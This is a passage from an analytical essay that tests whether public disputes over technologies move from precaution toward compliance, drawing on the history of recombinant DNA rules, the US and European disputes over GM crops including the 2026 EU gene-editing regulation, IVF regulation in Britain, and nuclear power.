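Experiments had only partly answered the original fear. The Falmouth conclusion was a consensus among experts, with some experimental support. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had tested K-12 and concluded that it posed no danger to people. But NIH did not propose its own programme of risk assessment until April 1979, four months after the first major relaxation. Talbot, himself an NIH official, claims only that experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes.

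The record of use is stronger evidence. Talbot reports that by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. By the same reasoning as for the collapsing roofs, if a million clones led to no accidents, the accident rate is unlikely to be much above 3 in a million. This calculation assumes that the clones were alike in risk and that somebody would have noticed an illness. Since most of the work used K-12, the record is also weak evidence about the safety of experiments with bacteria that do cause disease.

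The historian Susan Wright, whose work Brandt summarises, gives a less favourable account of the same years. In her telling, policy turned from preventing hazards to dismantling controls. The two accounts are compatible, since NIH could have been right about K-12 while under pressure from scientists who wanted to get on with their work.

Some of those scientists wanted to go further. In April 1981 the NIH committee discussed a proposal by Allan Campbell and David Baltimore to make the guidelines a voluntary code and abolish all penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar. The committee rejected the idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. This dispute was about effectiveness, but the people who had to obey the rules had started it, arguing that much of what the rules required no longer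 protected anybody.

The dispute doesn't appear to have reached the last part of the claimed sequence, in which compliance replaces the earlier subjects of disagreement, perhaps because most of the rules were gone before the industry grew large. The guidelines bound only recipients of federal money, so a private company could ignore them without breaking any national rule, although most firms said they would comply. Johnson's chronology from 1973 to 1982 includes hearings, revisions and committee votes but no alleged violation, though a list of official steps could easily miss an accusation that a university handled internally.

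### What became of the objections

The main objections had different fates.

| Objection | Kind of dispute | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered bacteria might escape and start an epidemic | Precaution | Tests, expert review and years of use answered it for K-12 |
| All research should stop until somebody has assessed the risks | Precaution | It appeared in bills in 1977 and had disappeared from the major bill of 1980 |
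| Scientists should not decide this alone | Legitimacy | NIH and some cities gave outsiders a role |
| The guidelines do not bind private companies | Effectiveness | Congress passed no law; NIH added a voluntary scheme in 1980 |
| The guidelines are stricter than the danger warrants | Effectiveness | NIH largely conceded the point between 1978 and 1982 |
| Somebody might use the technique to make weapons | Precaution | It moved to an arms treaty and later to biosecurity policy |
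| Nobody should redesign human beings | Legitimacy | It moved to debates on embryos, cloning and gene therapy |

No experiment could have settled whether scientists should decide alone, and NIH responded to the objection that they shouldn't by changing the membership of its committees. The national committee began with only scientists and gained two lay members in 1976. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee also needed at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Scientists could still outvote everyone else, so determined critics had reason to remain dissatisfied, but it had become harder to claim that nobody had consulted the public.

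Concern about weapons is a clearer case of an objection that changed over time. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) recounts that participants in the discussions around Asilomar deliberately separated accidents from intentional misuse. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already covered it. After terrorist incidents in the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001, misuse became a central concern of American policy on biology. By then the basic technique was about thirty years old and widely used, so a dispute over precaution had returned after the technology matured. The long safety record of K-12 did not address this dispute, because that record concerned accidents.

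The debate over releasing altered organisms into the environment also moved out of the original committee. The 1976 guidelines had postponed such experiments, and in 1986 the White House divided responsibility for the resulting products among the agencies that regulated food, farming and the environment. The debate over gene therapy, by contrast, returned to the committee. NIH (1996) proposed new arrangements for scientific, ethical and social oversight of experiments that transfer genes into people. The guidelines survived these changes, and the National Academies still describe them as the backbone of American biosafety oversight.

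The dispute over the rules for laboratory bacteria began with alarm and ended in minor technical amendments. The wider dispute over genetic engineering changed much less, because several of the larger questions had only moved to other committees, or out of committees altogether.

### Before Asilomar, and in West Germany

Starting the history in 1974 also affects the result. Brandt argues that Asilomar was one moment in a public debate over the "new biology" that had begun by the early 1960s. The geneticist Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate, was already promoting cloning and sperm banks as ways to improve humanity. At a London symposium in 1962, Muller, the molecular biologist Joshua Lederberg and other prominent scientists discussed how biology might remake society. Critics asked whether anyone should choose the superior parents and, if so, who.

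Demands for political control followed. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on the ethical and social questions raised by the new biology, and Lederberg and fellow Nobel laureate Arthur Kornberg testified against it. In 1971, three years before Berg's letter, the virologist Macfarlane Burnet called for a worldwide halt to genetic experiments on microbes that might cause disease. That same year Leon Kass, a biologist who had turned to ethics, argued that the real question was what kind of control to have and who should exercise it.

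The American debate fits the claimed order better if one includes these years, moving from legitimacy in the 1960s to precaution around 1974 and then to the effectiveness of the guidelines. But the first of these changes came too early for maturity to explain it. In 1975 recombinant DNA was three years old and had no practical use yet. The subject of the discussion and the people leading it had changed. A younger generation of biologists with no interest in breeding better humans was asking about laboratory accidents, and discussion at the Asilomar conference was limited to that question. When a citizen from Wisconsin wrote to Berg just before the conference to ask whether laboratories would soon be producing human beings, Berg replied that such matters were not its subject.

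Much of the public treated recombinant DNA and human cloning as parts of one enterprise, but many molecular biologists objected at the time that the two were separate. Nobody could have opposed recombinant DNA in 1962, because it did not exist, and copying a gene in a bacterium is very different from cloning a person. Still, a researcher who separates the disputes in advance has adopted the biologists' framing. It would be safer to do the count with the disputes combined and again with them separated, and report whether the answer changes.

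In West Germany, events followed a different order. Philosophers, theologians and biologists there had attacked Muller and Lederberg in the 1960s, often comparing their plans with Nazi eugenics, but this criticism stayed mostly within intellectual circles. After Asilomar, officials and scientists negotiated safety guidelines between 1975 and 1978, largely behind closed doors, and the government set up a central commission for biological safety. The research ministry then sought a federal law on genetic engineering, but the attempt failed in 1980 because research organisations resisted it. Until then, the expert debate resembled the American one.

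The wider public dispute grew afterwards and peaked in the mid-1980s. By then West Germany had had guidelines for most of a decade, and NIH had exempted most research in the United States from its own. Churches, trade unions, feminists, environmentalists and opponents of nuclear power had joined the dispute. Some of them raised ecological risks and the growing commercial use of the research, but the threat to humanity remained a central theme. In 1985 Rainer Flöhl, a leading science journalist who had attended Asilomar, concluded that genetic engineering threatened the essence of the human being more than ever.

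German and American critics had access to the same operating record, and both countries had rules, so neither the technology's maturity nor the existence of rules explains the difference between the countries. Brandt points to the 1978 birth in Britain of the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, which acted as a focusing event. With human embryos now outside the body, altering their genes no longer seemed like science fiction. Germans also remembered Nazi eugenics and already had organised protest movements. Brandt's evidence comes from books, magazines, hearings and letters rather than a count of claims, so it can't establish how the share of each kind of objection changed. It does show that fundamental objections were prominent long after the first safety rules, so the objections did not follow a fixed sequence.

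German molecular biologists tried to bring the discussion back to laboratory hazards. At a government hearing in 1979, the geneticist Peter Starlinger distinguished risks that could be clearly stated and, if necessary, disproved from risks out of science fiction. This distinction worked well for K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli, but it did not address the objection of someone who accepted that the bacteria were safe and still opposed altering human embryos.

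## Why did the dispute over genetically modified crops take different courses in the United States and Europe?

Biologists make a genetically modified crop by inserting a gene, often from another species, into a plant, which passes the new trait to its descendants. Two traits have dominated the world market since the mid-1990s. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a herbicide that kills the weeds around them, and insect-resistant crops produce a protein that kills certain pests.

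American farmers adopted genetically modified crops quickly. By 2000, according to government figures cited by Nisbet and Huge, modified varieties made up 26 per cent of the corn, 68 per cent of the soybeans and 69 per cent of the cotton planted in the United States. In the European Union, the only modified crop farmers could legally grow in 1997 was an insect-resistant maize. *The Swedish Media Debate on GMO Between 1994 and 2018* (Fischer and Hess, 2021) reports that it was still the only one on the market more than two decades later.

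Americans and Europeans had access to the same seeds and the same scientific record, so the age of the technology can't explain why their disputes diverged. Comparing the two is therefore a good way to look for other causes.

### How American rules narrowed the argument

The White House divided responsibility among federal agencies in 1986, after a lawsuit over field trials. In *Governance of Gene-edited Plants*, Kuzma (2022) recounts how researchers wanted to spray strawberry plants with Ice Minus, a bacterium altered to prevent frost damage. NIH approved small field trials. In 1983 three environmental groups and two individuals sued, arguing that NIH lacked the ecological expertise to decide and had breached the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions. An appeals court agreed in 1985 that NIH had not given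 those effects the attention the law required.

This was formally a compliance dispute over what would have been the first release of a modified organism into the environment. It could arise so early because the plaintiffs could use a general environmental law. Their underlying complaint was about precaution, that nobody had properly studied what the bacterium might do outdoors.

The case revived Congress's interest in biotechnology, and it held hearings. The Reagan administration favoured deregulation and feared that Congress would pass a special law on biotechnology. In 1986 the administration issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, on the grounds that engineered organisms pose the same kinds of risk as conventionally bred ones, that agencies should regulate the product and not the process that made it, and that existing laws were enough.

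Agencies then had to stretch existing laws. The Department of Agriculture used a 1957 law on plant pests. Biologists at the time used DNA from a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry new genes into plants, so the department could treat almost any modified crop as a possible pest, even if the new gene had nothing to do with disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated crops that make their own insecticide under pesticide law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in 1992 that modified foods needed no approval before sale and offered companies a voluntary consultation.

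While reviewing a genetically engineered hormone that makes cows give more milk, the FDA also ruled that social and economic effects were not grounds for refusing approval or requiring a label. It approved milk from treated cows in 1993 and the Flavr Savr, a tomato modified to stay fresh longer, in 1994, both without special labels.

An American who feared an allergic reaction could therefore raise a concern that an agency considered relevant, but someone who objected to a few companies owning the seed could not, because no agency treated ownership as its responsibility. Nisbet and Huge add that officials excluded uncertainty about long-term damage to health or the environment. The rules thus kept out most legitimacy claims and many precaution claims.

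### What two newspapers printed

Nisbet and Huge examined coverage of the dispute in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They searched a newspaper database for articles on plant biotechnology published up to the end of 2004, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and kept 767 news and opinion articles. The earliest was from 1978 and the next from 1983. They coded the articles themselves, and their chance-corrected agreement on a 20 per cent sample was at least 0.80 for every variable.

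They scored each article on nine frames. A frame received 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it dominated the article or appeared in its opening. A frame's average score over a period shows how prominent it was, but an average of 1 could mean either that every article mentioned the frame or that half the articles led with it and the rest ignored it.

The table gives the amount of coverage and the percentage of all articles that came from each kind of writer. The other articles came from foreign correspondents, news agencies, other opinion writers and authors whom the researchers couldn't classify. The yearly averages are calculated from the totals.

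| Period | Articles | Average per year | Science writers | Business reporters | Political and general reporters | Readers' letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–87 | 86 | 11 | 38% | 14% | 1% | 2% |
| 1988–94 | 99 | 14 | 23% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| 1995–97 | 33 | 11 | 15% | 27% | none | 15% |
| 1998–99 | 139 | 70 | 15% | 25% | 1% | 27% |
| 2000–02 | 305 | 102 | 9% | 32% | 12% | 13% |
| 2003–04 | 105 | 53 | 4% | 40% | 2% | 7% |

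Coverage rose slightly around the 1986 framework, to 31 articles in 1987, then stayed below 20 a year through most of the 1990s, while the FDA made its main decisions and farmers began planting. It peaked in 2000, when the two papers carried 155 articles on plant biotechnology, about as many as on food poisoning (158) and far fewer than on unsafe Firestone tyres (463). Only eight articles on plant biotechnology reached the front page.

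Policy and regulation was the most prominent frame in the first period, with an average score of 1.48, and it scored at least 1 in four of the six periods. The market prospects frame peaked at 1.21 in 1995–97, when investors were bidding up shares of Monsanto, the leading seed biotechnology company. Patents and ownership never scored above 0.24, although they mattered greatly to the industry.

Scientific uncertainty scored 1.17 in 1980–87, fell to its lowest level in the mid-1990s and rose again to 1.05 in 2000–02. Ethics began at 0.02 and reached its highest score, 0.38, in 2003–04. Political conflict rose from 0.22 to 0.63.

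These figures can't be converted into shares of the four kinds of dispute. The uncertainty frame includes both appeals to the precautionary principle and companies' dismissals of their critics' evidence as unsound. The ethics frame includes both the charge of "playing God" and the moral case for feeding the hungry. The ethics frame peaked in the years when President George W. Bush was urging European governments to drop their opposition for the sake of "a continent threatened by famine".

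Still, these figures do not fit the claimed shift well. If fundamental objections were prominent at first and then faded, discussion of ethics should have started high and then fallen. Discussion of uncertainty did fall as the crops came to market, but it rose again once farmers grew them on a large scale. Regulation was already the main subject at the start, probably because scientists and officials had been arguing over rules for recombinant DNA since 1974.

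Nisbet and Huge describe early American coverage of genetically modified crops as minimal and positive. Their counts firmly support "minimal". The support for "positive" is weaker. It rests more on earlier studies, because their own scores don't record whether an article was for or against the crops, and uncertainty was most prominent in those same years. If the description is broadly right, most American readers first encountered these crops as a promising business, and the dispute came later. Anyone who argues that such disputes begin with precaution would have to explain why these readers saw so little of it at first.

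### StarLink

American critics had their best chance to widen the dispute in 2000 with StarLink, a corn variety from the company Aventis that produced an insect-killing protein. The EPA had approved it only for animal feed because the protein resembled known human allergens in some respects.

Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, suspected that farmers and processors were mixing StarLink with other corn. A coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert paid for laboratory tests, which found StarLink in taco shells. Bohlen searched a newspaper database for a receptive reporter and chose Marc Kaufman of the *Washington Post*, who had been a political reporter for years. Kaufman checked the claim with government scientists and published the story on 18 September. Four days later, Kraft Foods recalled its taco shells nationwide. The FDA's recall in November covered more than 300 corn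 products. Aventis gave up its licence for StarLink and dismissed the head of its crop division, and estimates of its losses reached $100 million.

The accusation was about compliance, because corn barred from human food had been found in it. Bohlen immediately added a claim about the effectiveness of regulation, telling the *Post* that the discovery showed "a major regulatory failure". He and his allies also hoped to make officials reconsider the assumptions behind the whole policy on modified crops.

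They largely failed. Nisbet and Huge partly blame the timing, because the story broke during a close presidential election and then competed with the dispute over Florida's votes. They also point to editors' decision to give the story mostly to business and science reporters, who wrote about companies and regulations. Political and general reporters wrote 12 per cent of the coverage in 2000–02, compared with 25 per cent of the two papers' coverage of stem cell research in 2001. Polls found little public concern about modified crops even after StarLink.

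The companies' quick concessions may also have mattered. Nobody defended the presence of StarLink in taco shells, and taking the products off the shelves remedied the original complaint. When a rule is narrow, critics can point to a clear violation, but the accused can also make amends by correcting only that violation.

Nisbet and Huge see very little effect on regulation from the StarLink episode, but Kuzma notes that the EPA never again approved a crop for feed without approving it for food, and that the FDA issued stronger guidance on early safety evaluation in 2006. Both views can hold if the rules changed but the premises behind them did not. The agencies closed the gap that StarLink had exposed, but Congress passed none of the bills to require labels or approval before sale, and the principle of regulating the product remained in place.

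In a later violation, ProdiGene, which grew corn to produce pharmaceuticals, failed to clear stray plants from a field where soybeans for human food grew next. The Department of Agriculture fined it $250,000, and the company repaid the government $3 million for destroying the soybeans.

Environmental groups then allied with organic farmers, who could lose sales if pollen from modified crops reached their fields. Together they sued the Department of Agriculture for approving crops without a full environmental study. The department lost two cases in federal district courts, over alfalfa and bent grass, and in 2010 it completed its first full environmental impact statement on the commercial release of a modified crop. The plaintiffs also used the lawsuits to argue that the department should consider economic harm to farmers, a kind of consideration that the FDA had ruled out in the early 1990s.

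### Europe wrote precaution into law first

In 1990 the European Community passed Directive 90/220 on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. According to Bogner and Torgersen, the directive made precaution mandatory. European law treated genetic modification as a special process that needed its own rules, whereas American agencies looked at the finished product. Nisbet and Huge, drawing on the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff, add that European governments consulted environmental, consumer and labour groups early and gave weight to social and economic effects.

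The largest public dispute began about six years later. In 1996 British scientists linked a fatal human brain disease to earlier outbreaks of mad cow disease (BSE), after officials had denied the connection. Distrust of food regulators spread from Britain to other countries. That year Greenpeace campaigned to block shipments of genetically modified soybeans. British supermarkets had just begun selling paste made from modified tomatoes. The paste was popular at first but later attracted hostile publicity.

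In 1997 several governments said they would ban the one insect-resistant maize the European Union had authorised. An informal moratorium on new approvals followed, which Nisbet and Huge date from 1998 and Fischer and Hess from 1999. The United States challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003. European authorities began approving products again in 2004, although about thirty were still awaiting approval.

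Approval remained difficult because national ministers had to vote on each crop. Bogner and Torgersen cite research showing that these votes depended mostly on public opinion at home and the governing party's position. In 2015 the European Union stopped trying to make its members agree and let each country restrict or ban cultivation on its territory, even if the EU had authorised the crop.

### Precaution as reassurance, precaution as a barrier

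The precautionary principle was supposed to calm people about genetically modified crops, but it failed to do so. Bogner and Torgersen, researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment, argue that policymakers wanted the principle to help the crops reach the market. The reasoning was that critics would have less to fear if regulators promised to act on a serious suspicion of harm without waiting for proof. The Austrian parliament put the principle into its gene technology law in the early 1990s as a concession that would allow a smooth introduction.

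People soon read the precautionary principle as reversing the burden of proof. Since nobody can prove that a crop will never cause harm, opponents could always point to some remaining uncertainty. Governments also used the principle to keep out unwanted products and to make political decisions look scientific. Supporters answered with more risk science, and the two sides then argued over what the principle itself required. In Bogner and Torgersen's view, its effect on modified crops was symbolic and political, and it did little to reduce risks in practice.

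The focus on risk left out much of what bothered people about genetically modified food. Research traces their rejection of it mostly to unease about unnatural mixtures and industrial tinkering with food. Objectors had to express this unease as a fear of health hazards, and refuting those fears did not remove the unease.

European officials later tried a broader approach called responsible research and innovation, which grew out of the debate over nanotechnology in the 2000s. Developers and members of the public are supposed to discuss a technology's purpose and ethics while its design can still change, so that society gets products it wants. The European Union built the idea into its research programme for 2014–2020.

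Bogner and Torgersen find this approach disappointing as well. At an early stage there are few applications to discuss, so organisers must recruit people with no strong interest in the subject and explain the problem to them. By the time a product affects everyday life and people do care, its developers can rarely change course. Companies and campaign groups have little reason to give up their own interests for a balanced discussion. In practice, Bogner and Torgersen write, the approach often amounts to filling in boxes on grant applications. A discussion of gene-edited crops would probably repeat the old argument about whether they are risky.

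Bogner and Torgersen write that the conflict "petrified" as a result. They propose ending the argument about the technology, deciding what Europeans want from agriculture, and then judging each crop by whether it helps achieve that. They declare no commercial interest, and their criticism of a "participation industry" extends to their own field, technology assessment. But their article is an interpretation based on other people's studies, and it does not show that a government without the precautionary principle would have won acceptance for the crops.

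### Did the conflict really petrify?

Fischer, of the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, and Hess, an agricultural economist at the University of Hohenheim in Germany, studied 1,399 articles published between 1994 and 2018 in eight large Swedish newspapers and three farming publications. Two assistants judged whether each article gave a negative, neutral or positive impression of genetically modified organisms. Coverage in the general press was most negative in 1997, then became steadily less so and ended close to neutral. Most of the earlier research stopped around 2000 and so missed this change.

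The result is weaker than it looks, because Fischer and Hess added up each year's scores instead of averaging them. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles in one year, 60 negative, 20 neutral and 20 positive, for a total of −40. If it later prints 25 articles in the same proportions, the total is −10. The graph has moved three quarters of the way to neutral, even though the tone of the average article hasn't changed. Swedish coverage shrank after the 1990s, so some of the apparent softening may reflect a loss of interest. Other evidence suggests that part of it is real. Reporters almost entirely stopped using the hostile word "manipulated", and European opinion became slightly less negative in surveys.

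The subjects of the Swedish debate did not follow the claimed sequence either. An earlier study by the sociologist Anna Olofsson, which Fischer and Hess summarise, covered gene technology in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* from 1973 to 1994. It found that the focus moved from risk in the late 1970s to ethics in the early 1980s, regulation in the late 1980s and practical applications towards the 1990s. The fiercest part of the dispute began in 1996, after Swedes seemed to have moved on from the fundamental questions. The two studies differ in scope, since Olofsson included medicine and Fischer and Hess covered only food and farming, but a change of application can restart a dispute that people thought was settled.

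"Petrified" therefore describes European law and trade better than it describes European newspapers. The restrictions stayed in place while reporters wrote less about the crops and with less hostility. Public concern persisted. In a consumer cooperative's 2018 survey of 1,074 Swedes, slightly more than half were still worried about environmental effects, and almost half about the power of a few multinational companies.

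### Gene editing reopens the question

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding DNA from another species. The edited plant can be hard to distinguish from a conventionally bred one. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that gene-edited crops should go through the same assessment as older genetically modified crops. The court's adviser, the advocate-general, had proposed exempting them.

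The court relied on the lack of experience with targeted changes, in contrast to older methods of causing mutations in plants, which had a record of safety. This made operating experience part of the legal test, much as the claimed shift would suggest. But recombinant DNA had not received an exemption despite its long safety record, as Bogner and Torgersen point out, and nobody had specified how many years of safe use would be enough.

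The European Commission proposed new rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new law, Regulation 2026/1388, entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain subject to the existing rules on genetically modified organisms.

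The regulation creates two categories of plants, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of genetic changes of a kind that conventional breeding could also have produced. After a check, authorities will list these plants in a public database but otherwise treat them like ordinary plants, though sellers must label the seed. NGT-2 plants, which have more complex changes, will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and full labelling, and individual countries may ban their cultivation.

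For NGT-1 plants, European legislators have adopted something close to the American principle of 1986, that regulators should judge a plant by its characteristics. They have not extended it to older modified crops, and no plant engineered to tolerate herbicide or to produce a known insecticide can qualify. Those two traits have the longest commercial record, so crops with them should have been among the first to benefit if experience were the main reason for relaxing the rules. The legislators relaxed the rules for plants that resemble conventional ones, which suggests that unease about unnatural mixtures still matters.

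Parliament approved the regulation by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to *NGT update* (2026) in the trade publication Food Ingredients First. The objections reported there come from the organic movement, which sells food on the promise that it contains no modified plants. IFOAM Organics Europe, the movement's European association, called patents the most worrying unresolved issue and warned of concentrated control over the food system. Seed companies and food manufacturers, which expect to profit from the new plants, praised the regulation as balanced and based on science. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026), a note by patent attorneys with biotechnology clients, confirms that breeders can still patent the plants.

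These statements suggest that opponents now emphasize ownership more and safety less. That would be a shift towards concerns about legitimacy, the opposite of the claimed direction. But a few press statements are weak evidence of such a shift, and ownership is the obvious complaint for organic groups to stress after winning a ban on gene-edited plants in organic farming.

Around 2011, the US Department of Agriculture began to interpret its authority over plant pests narrowly, which left most gene-edited crops outside its review. Kuzma worries that, under the rules in force when she wrote in 2022, companies could sell such crops without telling the public. Campaigners found StarLink because they knew that it existed and what the EPA had approved it for. Without such information, few compliance disputes can start, and the absence of disputes would be little evidence that people were content.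 In 2026 the department was considering whether to replace its biotechnology rules altogether, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026), which argues for treating all engineered crops like conventional ones.

### Which explanation fits?

Nisbet and Huge favour an explanation based on policy venues, the institutions where decisions are made. American agencies kept the discussion technical and the number of participants small, while European decisions involved more groups and, eventually, ministers who had to answer to voters. This explanation fits the contrast between the two places and the absence of political reporters from the American coverage. However, public concern could also have influenced the choice of venue, because legislators take up a subject when voters already care about it. Venue explains the timing in Europe less well. The directive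 dates from 1990 and the uproar from 1996, and none of these studies reports a change of venue in 1996 that would account for it.

The rules have the same difficulty with timing, but they help explain why the dispute lasted. A law that singles out modified crops requires a new decision each time a company applies for approval, and each decision gives opponents another occasion to protest. Labels may matter even more, because European shoppers who disliked modified food could use them to avoid it, while American shoppers had no such labels.

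Public trust is the explanation that best fits the timing. The BSE scandal broke in 1996, the same year as the campaign against imported soybeans, and gave Europeans a recent example of officials being wrong about food. However, none of these studies measured trust before and after 1996, and several other events happened within about a year, including the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep. Policy also did not always match public opinion. Swedes were more sceptical than the average European, yet their government had never voted against an application to approve a modified crop.

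Retailers and food companies probably did more to prolong the dispute than to start it. British supermarkets were willing to sell the tomato paste until publicity turned against it. But once companies had promised customers food without modified ingredients, they could keep a product out even where the law allowed it. Swedish farmers may legally feed their animals imported modified soybeans, which are usually somewhat cheaper, but the national farmers' federation and the large dairies had adopted a voluntary policy against them. When they announced in April 2014 that they were considering dropping the policy, coverage in the farming press jumped, and they kept it. Customers' attitudes were not the only obstacle, since importers also considered the Swedish market too small to justify handling two separate supplies.

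The most plausible account combines these explanations. A loss of trust and an effective campaign started the European dispute just as modified food was arriving, and labels, company promises and repeated votes kept it going. American critics had no comparable scandal to point to in those years, and the agencies had already settled which objections counted. With only two main cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

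The new European regulation may help to show whether the law was the main barrier to modified crops in Europe. From July 2028, growers of NGT-1 plants will no longer need the authorisation that has kept most modified crops out. If the law was the main barrier, these plants should spread through European farming within a few years. Supermarkets could still check the public database and refuse to stock them, which would mean that the barrier was never mainly legal.

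## Do other technologies follow the same sequence?

Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops share a science, several laws and some opponents, so a pattern common to both could be specific to biotechnology. In-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb, is a helpful comparison. British doctors had been using IVF for twelve years before Parliament passed a law on it, whereas American biologists had safety rules for recombinant DNA before most of them had tried it.

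### In-vitro fertilisation: from moral objection to licence

In July 1978, in Oldham, England, Lesley Brown gave birth to the first child conceived by IVF. Many early objections concerned legitimacy. *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research* (Allum, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2017) recounts that some people had condemned contraception as a threat to the moral order because it allowed sex without reproduction, and that critics said much the same of IVF because it allowed reproduction without sex.

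In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report accepted IVF as a treatment and recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and laboratories. The committee found it harder to agree on research in which scientists study embryos and then destroy them. A majority would allow it for up to 14 days after fertilisation, but three members opposed it altogether. The committee addressed how people ought to treat an embryo by proposing a time limit that an inspector could check, but it declined to say when a human life begins to count.

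Parliament did not accept this compromise at first. The official record of the House of Commons shows how far its members moved.

| Year | Subject of the vote | To permit | To prohibit | Share to permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A private member's bill to ban embryo research | 66 | 238 | 22% |
| 1990 | Embryo research up to 14 days | 364 | 193 | 65% |
| 2008 | Research on embryos combining human and animal material | 336 | 176 | 66% |
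| 2015 | IVF using a donor's mitochondria to prevent inherited disease | 382 | 128 | 75% |

The 1985 figure exaggerates the early hostility, because fewer than half of all members voted and the bill's supporters had turned out in large numbers. The bill then ran out of parliamentary time. Even so, a large majority against embryo research was reversed within about five years.

No statute can have caused that swing, because none existed until the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. Medical bodies had set up a licensing scheme before then, but it was voluntary. Experience is a better explanation, although much of that experience was of benefits. Supporters could point to healthy children and grateful parents, and days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had screened for inherited disease. Scientists and patients had also campaigned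 hard to draw attention to the benefits.

The Act made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or to create one outside the body without a licence. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began issuing licences in 1991. Some later disputes were clearly about compliance. In 2015 a High Court judge reported that 51 clinics, nearly half of those licensed, had found anomalies in their records of who had consented to be a child's legal parent.

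The older question has partly reopened, however, in the debate over the 14-day limit. In 1984 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long, so the limit did not restrict research. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days, and the HFEA has since proposed a limit of 28. People who accepted 14 days as a settlement now have to decide whether the limit rested on a principle or was just convenient.

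Surveys also suggest that acceptance depends partly on regulation. About 65 per cent of Europeans approved of embryonic stem-cell research in both 2005 and 2010, according to Allum and colleagues, but this figure combines people who approved under the usual regulation with people who wanted tighter control. American support for stem-cell research rose from 40 per cent in 2002 to around 65 per cent in 2010. Over those years President George W. Bush restricted federal funding and vetoed two bills to extend it, and President Obama lifted the restrictions in 2009. Support ended at similar levels, but the status of the embryo remained a matter for presidents in the United States, while a licensing authority handled most of the decisions in Britain. That difference is easier to explain by where policy was made than by how mature the technology was.

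### Nuclear power: enthusiasm first

American civilian nuclear power began with very little dispute over its legitimacy. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress supervised it.

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, traces how American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns presented nuclear power from 1945 into the 1980s. It sorts the material into "packages", each consisting of a frame and the images and catchphrases that go with it. For about two decades, a package about progress had almost no competition. It held that the atom could destroy the world as a weapon but would improve it as a source of electricity.

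When part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966, the press took little notice. A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania dominated the news in March 1979. By then, environmentalists and consumer advocates had given journalists several critical accounts of nuclear power, including one in which officials served the industry and another in which the technology had escaped human control. Three Mile Island was also more alarming in itself, since well over 100,000 people left the area, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of framing. It does suggest that an accident becomes a focusing event more easily when critics already have an account of what it means.

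*What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, by Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, lists Three Mile Island among the single incidents that undermined years of careful regulatory work. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones give the accident less weight. They coded decades of magazine articles on nuclear power as favourable or critical and compared the trend with congressional hearings. Coverage turned from mostly favourable to mostly critical around the end of the 1960s, about ten years before the accident. More congressional committees then began to hold hearings, which also became more critical. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977.

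Orders for reactors had also collapsed before the accident. American utilities ordered 41 in 1973, a record according to the Department of Energy, and none for almost thirty years after 1978. The oil crisis of 1973 had slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and construction costs were rising, so opponents were only partly responsible for the collapse.

Baumgartner and Jones explain the change as a feedback loop between a technology's public image and the institutions that make decisions about it. Bad publicity draws in new committees, courts and state governments, and their proceedings generate more bad publicity. The courts' involvement makes the four kinds of dispute harder to separate. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had failed to follow the new National Environmental Policy Act. The ruling concerned compliance, but many people who welcomed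 it wanted no reactors at all.

Fundamental opposition to nuclear power was stronger in 1979 than in 1970, although the number of working reactors in the United States had grown from about twenty to about seventy. Under the claimed sequence, opposition should have declined as the technology matured. The best defence of the sequence is that nuclear power was arguably still young when opinion turned, because there were few reactors in 1970 and engineers were rapidly building larger ones. The early enthusiasm would then have been for a product that hardly existed, and the real dispute would have started when people saw power stations going up near them. That could explain why opposition started late, but not why it didn't then decline.

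### Nanotechnology and synthetic biology: the controversy that did not arrive

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials a few millionths of a millimetre across, and synthetic biology is the attempt to design organisms from standard genetic parts. Experts expected both to provoke a conflict like the European one over genetically modified crops. Marchant and colleagues quote a senior executive of the chip maker Intel who told Congress that nanotechnology must avoid the course that genetically modified organisms had taken.

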